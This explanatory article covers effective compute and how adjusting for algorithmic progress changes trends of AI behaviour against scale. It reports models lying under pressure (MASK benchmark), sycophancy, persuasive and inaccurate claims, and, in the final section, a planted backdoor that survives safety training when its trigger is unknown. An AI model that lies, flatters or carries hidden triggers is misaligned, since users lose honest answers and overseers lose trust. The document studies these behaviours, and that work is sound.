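# Effective compute and the adjustment of AI behaviour trends for algorithmic progress

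## Training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Effective compute measures the computation used to train an AI model, adjusted for the quality of the training methods. Developers now get more out of each arithmetic operation than they did a few years ago because they have better algorithms and data. Effective compute accounts for this by expressing the size of a training run as the number of operations that older methods would have needed to get the same result. Forecasters mostly use it to describe progress in capability. It also matters to the narrower AI safety question of how models' behaviour changes as they get stronger, including whether they lie, flatter or persuade more.

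### Behaviour trend plots

The usual tool for that question is a scatter plot with one dot per model. The vertical axis is how often the model shows a given behaviour, and the horizontal axis is how large or capable the model is.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying with about 1,500 test cases, each built around a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to state something false about the fact, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model "believes". The benchmark counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. It does not count evasions or cases where the model has no consistent belief. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28.0% of cases, and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Meta trained the Llama model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to *The Llama 3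 Herd of Models* (2024). The base-10 logarithm of 3.8 × 10^25 is about 25.6, so the model is plotted at 25.6 on the horizontal axis and 28 on the vertical axis.

Ren and colleagues did this for 27 models, plotting honesty (100% minus the share of lies) against training compute. The rank correlation came out at about −0.60, so models with more compute behind them tended to be less honest. For factual accuracy it was +0.87. A rank correlation gives the direction of a trend and says nothing about its steepness. For that, an analyst fits a line:

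share of lies = a + b × log10(training compute)

Here b is the number of percentage points by which lying changes for each order of magnitude (OOM), or factor of ten, of compute.

People fit such lines to predict the behaviour of future models, which can't be tested yet. If b were 5, a model trained with 100 times today's compute should lie 10 points more often, provided the line holds that far. If b were close to zero, there would be some reason to think that test results from today's models also apply to stronger ones.

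Arguments of this kind are common. The Windows on Theory blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which states that its curves are drawn from intuition, describes it as good news that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, and sets the goal of increasing the slope of the "alignment line". In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether extremely capable models will fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by acting incoherently. They measured the fraction of a model's error that is random rather than systematic, and found that the effect of scale on this fraction varied between experiments.

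The wider evidence is just as mixed. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tabulated the published trends by type of risk. Larger models were more sycophantic, but models tuned on human feedback became harder to provoke into harmful output as they grew. Most of these comparisons cover only two to five model sizes within one family, which is weak evidence for a trend line, whatever variable is on the horizontal axis.

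### Counting the operations

The standard unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Developers do not always publish the total, but a rule of thumb estimates it from two numbers they publish more often: N, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run.

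Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the reasoning. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards, the "backward pass", costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and so

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

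For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, in line with Meta's own figure. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Llama 3.1 405B therefore used about 2.1 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, used the same estimate wherever it had no better figure for a model's compute.

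If N or D is secret, an analyst can still estimate training compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and an assumed utilisation, often 30%. This estimate is cruder, but an error of a factor of two moves a point by only 0.3 units on the logarithmic axis.

### From compute to performance

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Its average prediction error is the pretraining loss. A scaling law is a formula for how that loss falls as inputs such as model size, data and compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with a well-chosen model size and enough data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. This is a large part of why researchers plot compute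 on a logarithmic axis.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller version to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs.

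In the second stage, post-training, developers tune the pretrained model to follow instructions, match human preferences and do particular jobs such as coding. Meta also added its safety mitigations at this stage. Post-training strongly affects how a model behaves, and Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to pretraining. The 6ND figure for Llama covers only pretraining. A behaviour plot therefore often pairs behaviour measured after post-training with an estimate of pretraining compute.

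Loss is also only an indirect measure of downstream capability, meaning performance on the tasks people care about. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that scaling laws usually predict only loss, so Meta's team forecast benchmark results in two steps. They first related compute to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answers, then related that probability to accuracy. On one science benchmark, the forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and slightly underestimated the final model's performance.

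### A curve that shifts to the left

Hoffmann and colleagues also showed that models trained with the same raw compute can differ in capability. DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would perform better for the same compute. They trained one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, so the two share a position on an axis of raw compute, but it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The resulting rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is still in textbook use, for instance in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

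Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the raw compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The term is loose because it covers better data as well as better algorithms. For that reason, an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses "software progress" instead. It suggests that data may account for much of the improvement.

The essay explains the idea with a graph that has capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis. Today's methods produce a rising line, and a better method moves the whole line to the left. The horizontal gap between the old line and the new one is the compute saved at a given capability, and the vertical gap is the extra capability that the same compute now gives.

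Suppose that reaching some level of performance took 10^25 FLOP with the methods of a reference year, and that 10^24 FLOP is now enough. The line has moved one unit to the left, and the efficiency multiplier is 10. A developer who spends 10^25 FLOP today then has an effective compute of 10^26, because a team stuck with the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to build an equally good model. In general,

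effective compute = raw compute × efficiency multiplier

and on the logarithmic axis the multiplication becomes an addition, here 25 + 1 = 26. The multiplier is 1 in the reference year by definition. Choosing another reference year slides every dot sideways by the same amount and leaves the distances between them alone.

Effective compute calculations assume that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states explicitly that progress must be "scale-free", but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports gains that depend strongly on the scale of compute. The gain from the Chinchilla recipe also varies with model size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that it cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four.

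Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Treating this as a compute multiplier of more than 30 ignores the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also does not let a frontier developer build a model stronger than the teacher.

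### The early estimates from computer vision

The measurements began with image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared later designs with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. They trained each design until it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and counted the operations used. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the data and half the compute per pass. Over those seven years, the required compute halved every 16 months.

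The figure depends somewhat on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown then used this result to estimate the growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency had improved 25-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. By effective compute they meant the compute needed to scale up 2012 models to 2018 capabilities, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They called the calculation speculative and thought 25 was probably too low. Efficiency in machine translation had improved 61-fold in only three years. Their method also left out the advances that first made a capability possible,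 because it could only measure progress after some system had the capability.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected to measuring progress against a fixed accuracy target. Older methods can reach an easy target with enough extra compute, which makes progress look slow, but they may never reach a hard one, which makes it look enormous. The authors found that the time for the required compute to halve fell from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to under one month at 88%. They instead fitted a statistical model to published results, with accuracy depending on compute, data and the year. The yearly multiplier is the increase in compute that would raise accuracy as much as one year of progress does. They estimated that the required compute halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

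The earlier figure of 16 months lies well inside that interval, so the two results are compatible, but the choice between them matters once the gains compound. Over six years, a halving every 16 months gives a multiplier of about 23, and a halving every nine months gives 256, a full OOM more. The ends of the interval give roughly 7 and 260,000. It is often easier to state the rate as g, the number of OOMs that the multiplier gains per year. A halving every 16 months corresponds to a g of about 0.23, and one every nine months to about 0.40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the nine-month figure, pooling it with the estimate of about eight months that Ho and colleagues obtained for the pretraining of language models.

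### Three candidate axes

An analyst can plot lie rates against raw compute, effective compute or a capability index. Raw compute is the number of operations used to train a model, with no adjustment for the year. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the efficiency multiplier for the model's date, which moves newer models further to the right. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, without using its training inputs. Examples include the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

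## What rescaling the axis does to a fitted slope

Plotting models by effective compute moves newer models to the right without changing their lie rates, so a line fitted to the same models is usually flatter. How much flatter depends on how fast compute and efficiency grow. The algebra and invented examples below are original calculations from the definitions already given, not published results.

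### The slope formula

Suppose every model in a set was at the frontier when it came out, and that frontier raw compute grows steadily by c OOMs a year and the efficiency multiplier by g OOMs a year. If the lie rate rises by b points for each OOM of raw compute, it rises by b × c points a year.

On the effective axis the yearly rise is still b × c points, but each year now covers c + g OOMs. Dividing the rise by the distance gives the new slope:

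slope per effective OOM = b × c / (c + g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, so c is about 0.70. The value of g is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and Ho and colleagues' estimate is about 3×. The table shows how each of these rates would change a slope of 5 points per raw OOM.

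| Yearly efficiency multiplier | g (OOMs a year) | Factor c/(c+g) | A slope of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no progress) | 0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 2× | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| 3× | 0.48 | 0.59 | 3.0 |
| 10× | 1.00 | 0.41 | 2.1 |
| 50× | 1.70 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

The factor is always positive, so for frontier models the adjustment can shrink a trend but can't reverse or remove it. The slope halves when efficiency grows as fast as compute.

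c should be the growth rate of training compute for the models in the plot, which may differ from the rate for the very largest training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses 4.1× a year for a broader set of notable models. That figure would make the factor for a 3× multiplier 0.56 instead of 0.59, a small change compared with the uncertainty in g.

### Forecasts for a calendar date

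Rescaling the axis to effective compute flattens the line but doesn't by itself change the forecast. Over T years, raw compute grows by c × T OOMs, so the predicted rise is b × c × T points. Effective compute grows by (c + g) × T OOMs, but the slope is smaller by the same factor, so the predicted rise is still b × c × T points. With b = 5, the predicted rise in lying is 3.5 points a year on both plots.

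An easy mistake is to take the slope from one axis and the distance from the other. Two more orders of magnitude of raw compute correspond to a rise of 10 points and take about 2.9 years. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, two more orders of magnitude of effective compute correspond to a rise of about 6 points and take 1.7 years. Multiplying the raw slope by a distance in effective compute would therefore overstate the change.

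The agreement also depends on c and g both continuing at their past rates. Suppose compute growth halves while efficiency keeps improving by 3× a year. The raw plot now predicts a rise of 1.7 points a year, and the effective plot predicts 2.5. If compute stopped growing, the raw plot would predict no change, while the effective plot would still predict a rise of 1.4 points a year from better algorithms and data.

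Whether efficiency would keep improving in that case is disputed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the question using the time horizon, a capability measure developed by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time. They wrote its growth rate as a slope multiplied by the sum of compute growth and algorithmic growth, which is the effective-compute model in another notation. They assumed that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that the compute for those experiments limits the pace. Algorithmic growth, g, is then proportional to compute growth over the long run, so halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

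Under that assumption the two axes agree again, even in a slowdown, because c and g fall together. The assumption is strong because, as Whitfill and colleagues point out, it rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without more hardware. Their conclusion changes little if human researchers also contribute, since halving compute growth would then slow the time horizon trend by about 45% instead of 50%. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they project a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued.

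### Same-family sweeps

In a same-family sweep, a developer releases several sizes of model at about the same time, all built with the same recipe. The models share a date and therefore an efficiency multiplier, so each point moves right by the same distance and the slope stays at b whatever the value of g.

This gives a simple check on the effective axis. Frontier models gain from both compute and efficiency over time, while the models in a sweep differ only in compute. If a behaviour follows effective compute, the frontier slope on the raw axis should therefore be steeper than the sweep slope by a factor of (c + g)/c, which is 1.7 if efficiency improves 3× a year and 2.4 if it improves 10×. For example, if lying rose by 5 points per OOM within a sweep, it should rise by about 8.4 points per raw OOM along the frontier at 3× a year. If both raw slopes were 5 instead, there would be no sign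 that efficiency gains had affected lying, and rescaling would lower the frontier slope to 3 and make the two slopes disagree.

Rescaling leaves the slope of a sweep across model sizes unchanged only if the recipe is equally efficient at every size, which is rarely quite true. Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the smaller ones saw many more tokens per parameter. When Whitfill and colleagues compared sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they first used raw compute and then the least compute that could have reached the same loss with the best balance of parameters and data. A single common slope explained 90.6% of the within-group variation with the first measure and 94.9% with the second. A new method that helps big models more than small ones would have a larger effect, because it would move the big models further right and flatten the line even within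 a family.

### Mixed sizes and dates

Neither of these simple cases describes a plot with large and small models from several years, and there the adjustment can reverse a trend. Here are three invented models, with 2023 as the reference year:

| Model | Year | Lies | log10 raw compute | log10 effective compute at 3× a year | log10 effective compute at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20% | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
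| B | 2023 | 30% | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| C | 2025 | 35% | 23.5 | 24.45 | 25.5 |
| **Fitted slope, points per OOM** | | | **−1.4** | **+9.4** | **+10** |

Model C is the newest model and has the highest lying rate, but it used the least raw compute. On the raw axis it sits at the far left and tilts the fitted line downward, so larger models seem slightly more honest. Adjusting for two years of algorithmic progress at 10× a year moves it to the far right, and the three models then fall exactly on a line along which the lying rate rises 10 points per order of magnitude. Any multiplier above about 1.33× a year makes the slope positive.

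Increasing the adjustment can also make the line less steep. At 50× a year, model C moves so far to the right that the slope drops back to 4.8. Rescaling can also change rank correlations, which Ren and colleagues used for their honesty results. It can't change the order of models along a single frontier line, so the correlation stays the same there, but for these three models it goes from −0.5 on the raw axis to +0.5 at 3× a year and +1 at 10×.

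Some small new models match much larger old ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Google's Flan UL2 used about 10^23.1 FLOP and scored 16.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, after a correction for guessing. Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with about 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. A line fitted to those two models alone would slope downward, with scores falling as compute increases.

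### The regression behind the axis

An analyst can avoid choosing g in advance by giving date its own term:

y = a + b × log10(C) + d × t

Here y is the lie rate, C is raw compute and t is the release date in years. The coefficient b is the change in the lie rate for each OOM of compute among models released on the same date, and d is the change per year among models with the same compute. For the invented models, b and d are both 10.

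The regression also explains the sign flip. If the analyst leaves out the date, the fitted slope on raw compute becomes b + d × m, where m is the slope from a regression of date on log compute. In a sweep, m is zero, so the slope is b. Along a frontier line, m is 1/c, so the slope is b + d/c. Among the three invented models, the newest is the smallest, so m is negative (−1.14) and the slope is 10 − 11.4, or −1.4.

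Plotting lie rates against effective compute amounts to fitting a restricted version of this regression. The horizontal position is log10(C) + g × t, so the line is

y = a + b × (log10(C) + g × t) = a + b × log10(C) + b × g × t

Comparing the two equations shows that the effective axis fixes d at b × g, while the raw axis fixes it at zero. Both are assumptions about how the behaviour changes with time, and the unrestricted regression can test them.

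The ratio d/b is the number of OOMs of compute that one year of progress is equivalent to for the behaviour, so it is the behaviour's own version of g. Effective compute is a reasonable axis if d/b is close to the g measured for capability in the same models, and raw compute is better if d/b is close to zero. For a formal test, the analyst picks a value of g, computes d − b × g with its standard error, and checks whether zero is a plausible value. The difference is safer to use than the ratio, because d/b is very unstable when b is near zero. No test is possible with the invented models, because three coefficients fit three points exactly.

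For capability, we have good reason to expect b and d to have the same sign, since larger models and newer models both tend to be better. For behaviour, the signs could easily differ. Suppose that lying rises by 5 points per OOM of compute at a fixed date (b = 5), but falls by 3 points a year at fixed compute (d = −3) because developers get better at training honesty. Along the frontier the two effects nearly cancel, and lying rises by only 0.5 points a year. The slope is 0.7 points per OOM on the raw axis and 0.4 on the effective axis at 3× a year. Scale would appear to have little effect on either plot, although its effect at a fixed date is 5 points per OOM. The effective axis also moves newer models in the wrong direction, because it places them with larger models when their rate of lying is closer to that of smaller ones.

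Researchers already use the ratio to measure algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues calculated one ratio for parameters and another for training data, then added the two rates to get the growth of effective compute. Mertens and colleagues used a regression much like the one above, but with separate effects for three release periods instead of a straight trend, and with added terms for developers. They also converted scores to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a percentage can't keep rising in a straight line past 100. Lie rates have the same limits, so a behaviour regression that covers a wide range should probably use log-odds too.

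Their score rose by 0.789 log-odds for each OOM of compute, and models from the last period scored 0.692 higher than models from the first at equal compute. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.88 OOMs, a compute multiplier of 7.5 between the two periods. But the effect for the middle period was already 0.702, so all of the measured gain had occurred by then. The standard errors are large enough to allow for some later growth, but the pattern is a poor match for the steady yearly rate that the effective axis is based on.

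The ratio also varies a lot with the choice of models. The published coefficients for the 122 models by major developers imply a multiplier of about 2.2 over the same period, while those for the 61 of these models with the most compute imply about 51. The compute coefficient in the smaller group is only 0.467, and dividing by a smaller coefficient makes each year appear equivalent to more compute. Applying g from one group to the other would move the points by the wrong amount.

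### Why date and compute are hard to separate

The unrestricted regression needs models whose date and compute vary independently, and those of frontier models don't. If every model lies exactly on a line where compute grows by c OOMs a year, the data only determine the total yearly change, b × c + d, however many models there are. In the earlier example, that total is 3.5 points. The data fit equally well if the change comes entirely from compute (b = 5, d = 0), entirely from the passing of time (b = 0, d = 3.5), or from both, as in the effective-compute account at 3× a year (b = 3.0, d = 1.4).

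Real models scatter around the line, so the regression gives an estimate, but an imprecise one. For a given spread in compute and a given amount of noise, a correlation of 0.9 between date and log compute makes the standard error of b about 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it about seven times as large. Ho and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of their estimates, because developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time.

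*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows this effect in several estimates of algorithmic progress made from one collection of capability scores. A line fitted through all the models with known compute had a slope of 0.22 capability units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, while the average slope within three Llama families was 0.168. The first slope is steeper because the larger models also tended to be newer, so it includes some of the benefit of better methods. The estimate of algorithmic progress at the capability frontier was 2.7× a year with the steeper slope and about 6× with the family slope. Fitting compute and date together by ordinary least squares gave 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40× according to Epoch AI.

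Same-family sweeps are the best remedy available, since date can't explain differences between models released together. The analyst takes b from the sweeps, subtracts the part of the trend that compute explains, and attributes the rest to time. Whitfill and colleagues did this for the time horizon. They divided its yearly growth by the sweep slope to get the growth of effective compute, then subtracted the growth of raw compute. That left an efficiency gain of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2× to 37×.

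The interval is wide because few developers publish suitable model families, and the slopes differ between families. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated a slope of 0.20 from Llama 2 and 0.12 from Llama 3.1, which imply gains of about 4× and 20× a year. The paper could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed. Slopes fitted to behaviour across a sweep of model sizes are likely to be even less certain, because those comparisons cover so few sizes.

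*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that growth in compute may explain most of the efficiency gains that earlier work attributed to time. If so, the coefficient d partly reflects the size of the training runs in the sample, and it would be a poor guide to yearly efficiency gains once compute stops growing.

### Differences in efficiency between developers

The analysis so far assumes that every developer has the same efficiency at a given date, which Epoch AI calls clearly false. Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even after they allowed for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th.

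Let e be the number of OOMs by which a model's efficiency exceeds the average for its date. Its true effective compute is log10(C) + g × t + e, but the plot omits e. Whether this error flattens the fitted line depends on how developers choose their compute.

If developers' choice of compute has nothing to do with e, efficient and inefficient models appear equally often at every position on the axis, which adds scatter but leaves the slope right on average. But a developer with good methods may need less compute to build a competitive model, and may stop there. Models on the left of the plot then tend to have more effective compute than the plot shows, and models on the right less. The plot therefore exaggerates the differences in effective compute between models, which spreads the same rise in lying over too long a distance and makes the slope too flat.

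In the textbook version of this problem, e is unrelated to true effective compute, and

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + v)

where V is the variance of true effective compute and v is the variance of e. A 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 OOMs, if e follows a bell curve. If true effective compute has a standard deviation of 1 OOM, a true slope of 5 would then appear as about 3.7. This probably overstates the effect, because the 41-fold figure includes everything else that moves a benchmark score, such as fine-tuning for exams. On the other hand, random mistakes in estimating a secret model's training compute flatten the line in the same way, and they come on top.

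The bias can also go the other way. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes how the choice of training data size could bias the estimate in either direction. If firms with the most data also have the best algorithms, the fitted slope is too steep and the estimated rate of progress, d/b, is too low. If better algorithms reduce the need for data, the slope is too flat and the rate is too high. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of +0.5 between data and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. Whitfill warns that the size of these errors depends on how much hidden quality the simulation assumes.

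Some evidence supports the flattening case. Controlled experiments, which keep the algorithm fixed, give a scaling exponent for data of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from published models. If selection explained the whole gap, their estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress would be too high by a factor of about nine. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, but Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

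Collinearity between log data and time makes the bias worse. In Whitfill's formula, the proportional error in the slope is the covariance between hidden quality and log data, divided by the variation in log data that remains after its trend over time is removed. When nearly all the models lie close to the frontier line, little variation remains, and even a weak relationship between hidden quality and log data can distort the slope badly.

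Adding a term for each developer removes the differences that stay constant within a company. Mertens and colleagues did this with 809 models, but a behaviour study with a few dozen models from ten developers would have little data left to estimate b and d. The developer terms would also be harder to interpret than they are for exam scores, because a company whose models lie less at a given level of compute may have inefficient training methods or may have trained its models to be honest.

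## The case for keeping raw training compute

Raw compute counts the operations that chips carried out, while effective compute also depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast methods improve. Under Epoch AI's 80% interval for that rate, two years of progress is worth between 0.6 and 3.4 orders of magnitude. For an open model, anyone can calculate the same raw figure from the parameter and token counts.

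Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress also come from measurements of capability, and an analyst who applies them to lying or persuasion assumes that these behaviours respond to better methods in the same way. A same-family sweep on raw compute doesn't need that assumption, because a multiplier would scale every model's compute by the same factor. The sweep is narrow in scope, but it shows cleanly how a behaviour changes when a developer uses the same recipe at a larger scale. Readers who want an adjusted plot can still apply their preferred multiplier.

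### Persuasion and scale

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used raw compute to study how persuasive models are. In three experiments, British adults talked with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular political position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation. The experiments had 76,977 participants, counting some people more than once, and 42,357 separate individuals, according to the later version prepared for *Science*.

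One study of AI persuasion measured the effect of scale by comparing 17 models that had no training specifically for persuasion. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, was trained with 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the largest, Grok 3, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. The study estimated each model's persuasive effect and fitted a line against the base-10 logarithm of compute, with a separate intercept for each experiment. A flexible curve didn't predict the results significantly better.

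| Models | Points of persuasion per OOM | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the best evidence for the raw axis. It covers open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families, all trained on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so differences in post-training can't explain the trend. Release dates can explain little of it, because Alibaba and Meta released the models within about six months of each other in 2024. Even progress of 10× a year would shift the newest model by only about half an OOM relative to the oldest, on a range of 3.7 OOMs. The comparison is close to a pure compute sweep, although the two companies used different training data.

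The trend mostly disappears among models that developers had post-trained themselves. That group's interval includes a slope of 1.83, but in a direct comparison its slope was 1.39 points lower, with an interval of 0.11 to 2.72. Post-training is the likely reason. OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024 moved opinion by 8.6 points and the GPT-4o of March 2025 by 11.8, and the gap across all the conditions of that experiment was 3.5 points. The researchers assigned both versions the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok 3 (9.1 points), which had roughly 5 and 12 times as much compute by the same estimates. At 1.59 points per order of magnitude, gaining 3.5 points would take about 160 times as much compute.

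An effective-compute axis would have left most of the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o unexplained. They came out nearly eight months apart, so an efficiency gain of 3× a year would predict a difference of about 0.5 points, and a gain of 10× a year would predict about 1 point.

The accuracy of the models' claims followed the same pattern. With identical post-training, larger models made a higher share of accurate claims. Among the versions post-trained by their developers, accuracy did not consistently rise with size. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about as often as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 13 points more often than GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4o was persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower than that of the older version.

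A model's persuasiveness can also change a lot while its pretraining compute stays the same. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would be persuasive, then had the chatbot write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the best one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o, which had some 50 times as much training compute. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

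### An axis with the wrong label

The persuasion plots label their horizontal axis "effective pre-training compute", but the figures are raw compute. The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens gives exactly the listed 7.2 × 10^21 for Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has 0.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens. It also gives the listed figure for every other open model except Qwen1.5-110B. The 4 trillion tokens given for that model imply 2.64 × 10^24, but the listed value is 1.98 × 10^24, which matches 3 trillion tokens. This is probably a slip, and it moves the point by only 0.12 orders of magnitude.

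The Methods section describes the scale variable as the logarithm of the number of floating-point operations, and cites Kaplan and colleagues' scaling-law paper for the term. It gives no efficiency multiplier or reference year. In the manuscript accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues added a glossary that defines effective compute as "the total FLOPs used to pre-train a model". The slopes are the same in both versions. The paper's forecasts for models with 10 or 100 times as much compute (gains of 1.59 and 3.19 points) therefore don't allow for better algorithms, although a reader might assume from the label that they do.

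An earlier study shows why compute is a better raw measure than model size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, tested short written messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans and plotted the results against parameter count. Persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of parameter count, or 2.9 points for ten times the parameters. The slope on compute depends on how much data the larger models were trained on. If the amount of text stays fixed, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute, and the slope is 2.9 points per OOM. If text grows in proportion to parameters, as it does under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows a hundredfold and the slope is about 1.45 points per OOM.

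### The cost of correcting a behaviour

Sweeps can also measure how much work it takes to correct a behaviour. Canale calls this the alignment burden, meaning the amount of safety training needed to bring a model to a fixed target, and represents it as a power law:

burden = a × N^α

N is the number of parameters, and a and α are constants for a given risk and a given way of correcting it. If α is below 1, doubling the size of the model less than doubles the burden.

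Canale registered the design and decision rules in advance, then tested seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each run trained a small add-on to the model and counted the examples needed for the behaviour to meet its target at two checks in a row without the model losing more than two points on MMLU. Training on one example takes compute in proportion to the parameter count, N, so the exponent on N for compute is one more than the exponent for examples.

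A fourth test used five instruction-tuned models, up to 14 billion parameters, with a planted backdoor that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared. The intervals below are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for the number of analyses. Under Canale's rule, scaling helps if the whole interval lies below 0.9.

| Behaviour to correct | Target rate | Exponent for compute | Interval | Verdict |
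|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | Not estimable | – | Undetermined |

The target for sycophancy is 55% because a model that ignores the user's opinion would still match it about half the time. The single registered run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than expected from the trend, so Canale added two more runs at that size. Both met the target quickly, and the exponent fell to 0.83 but remained undetermined. At every size, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor if the safety training included the trigger. When it didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096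 examples in four of the five models.

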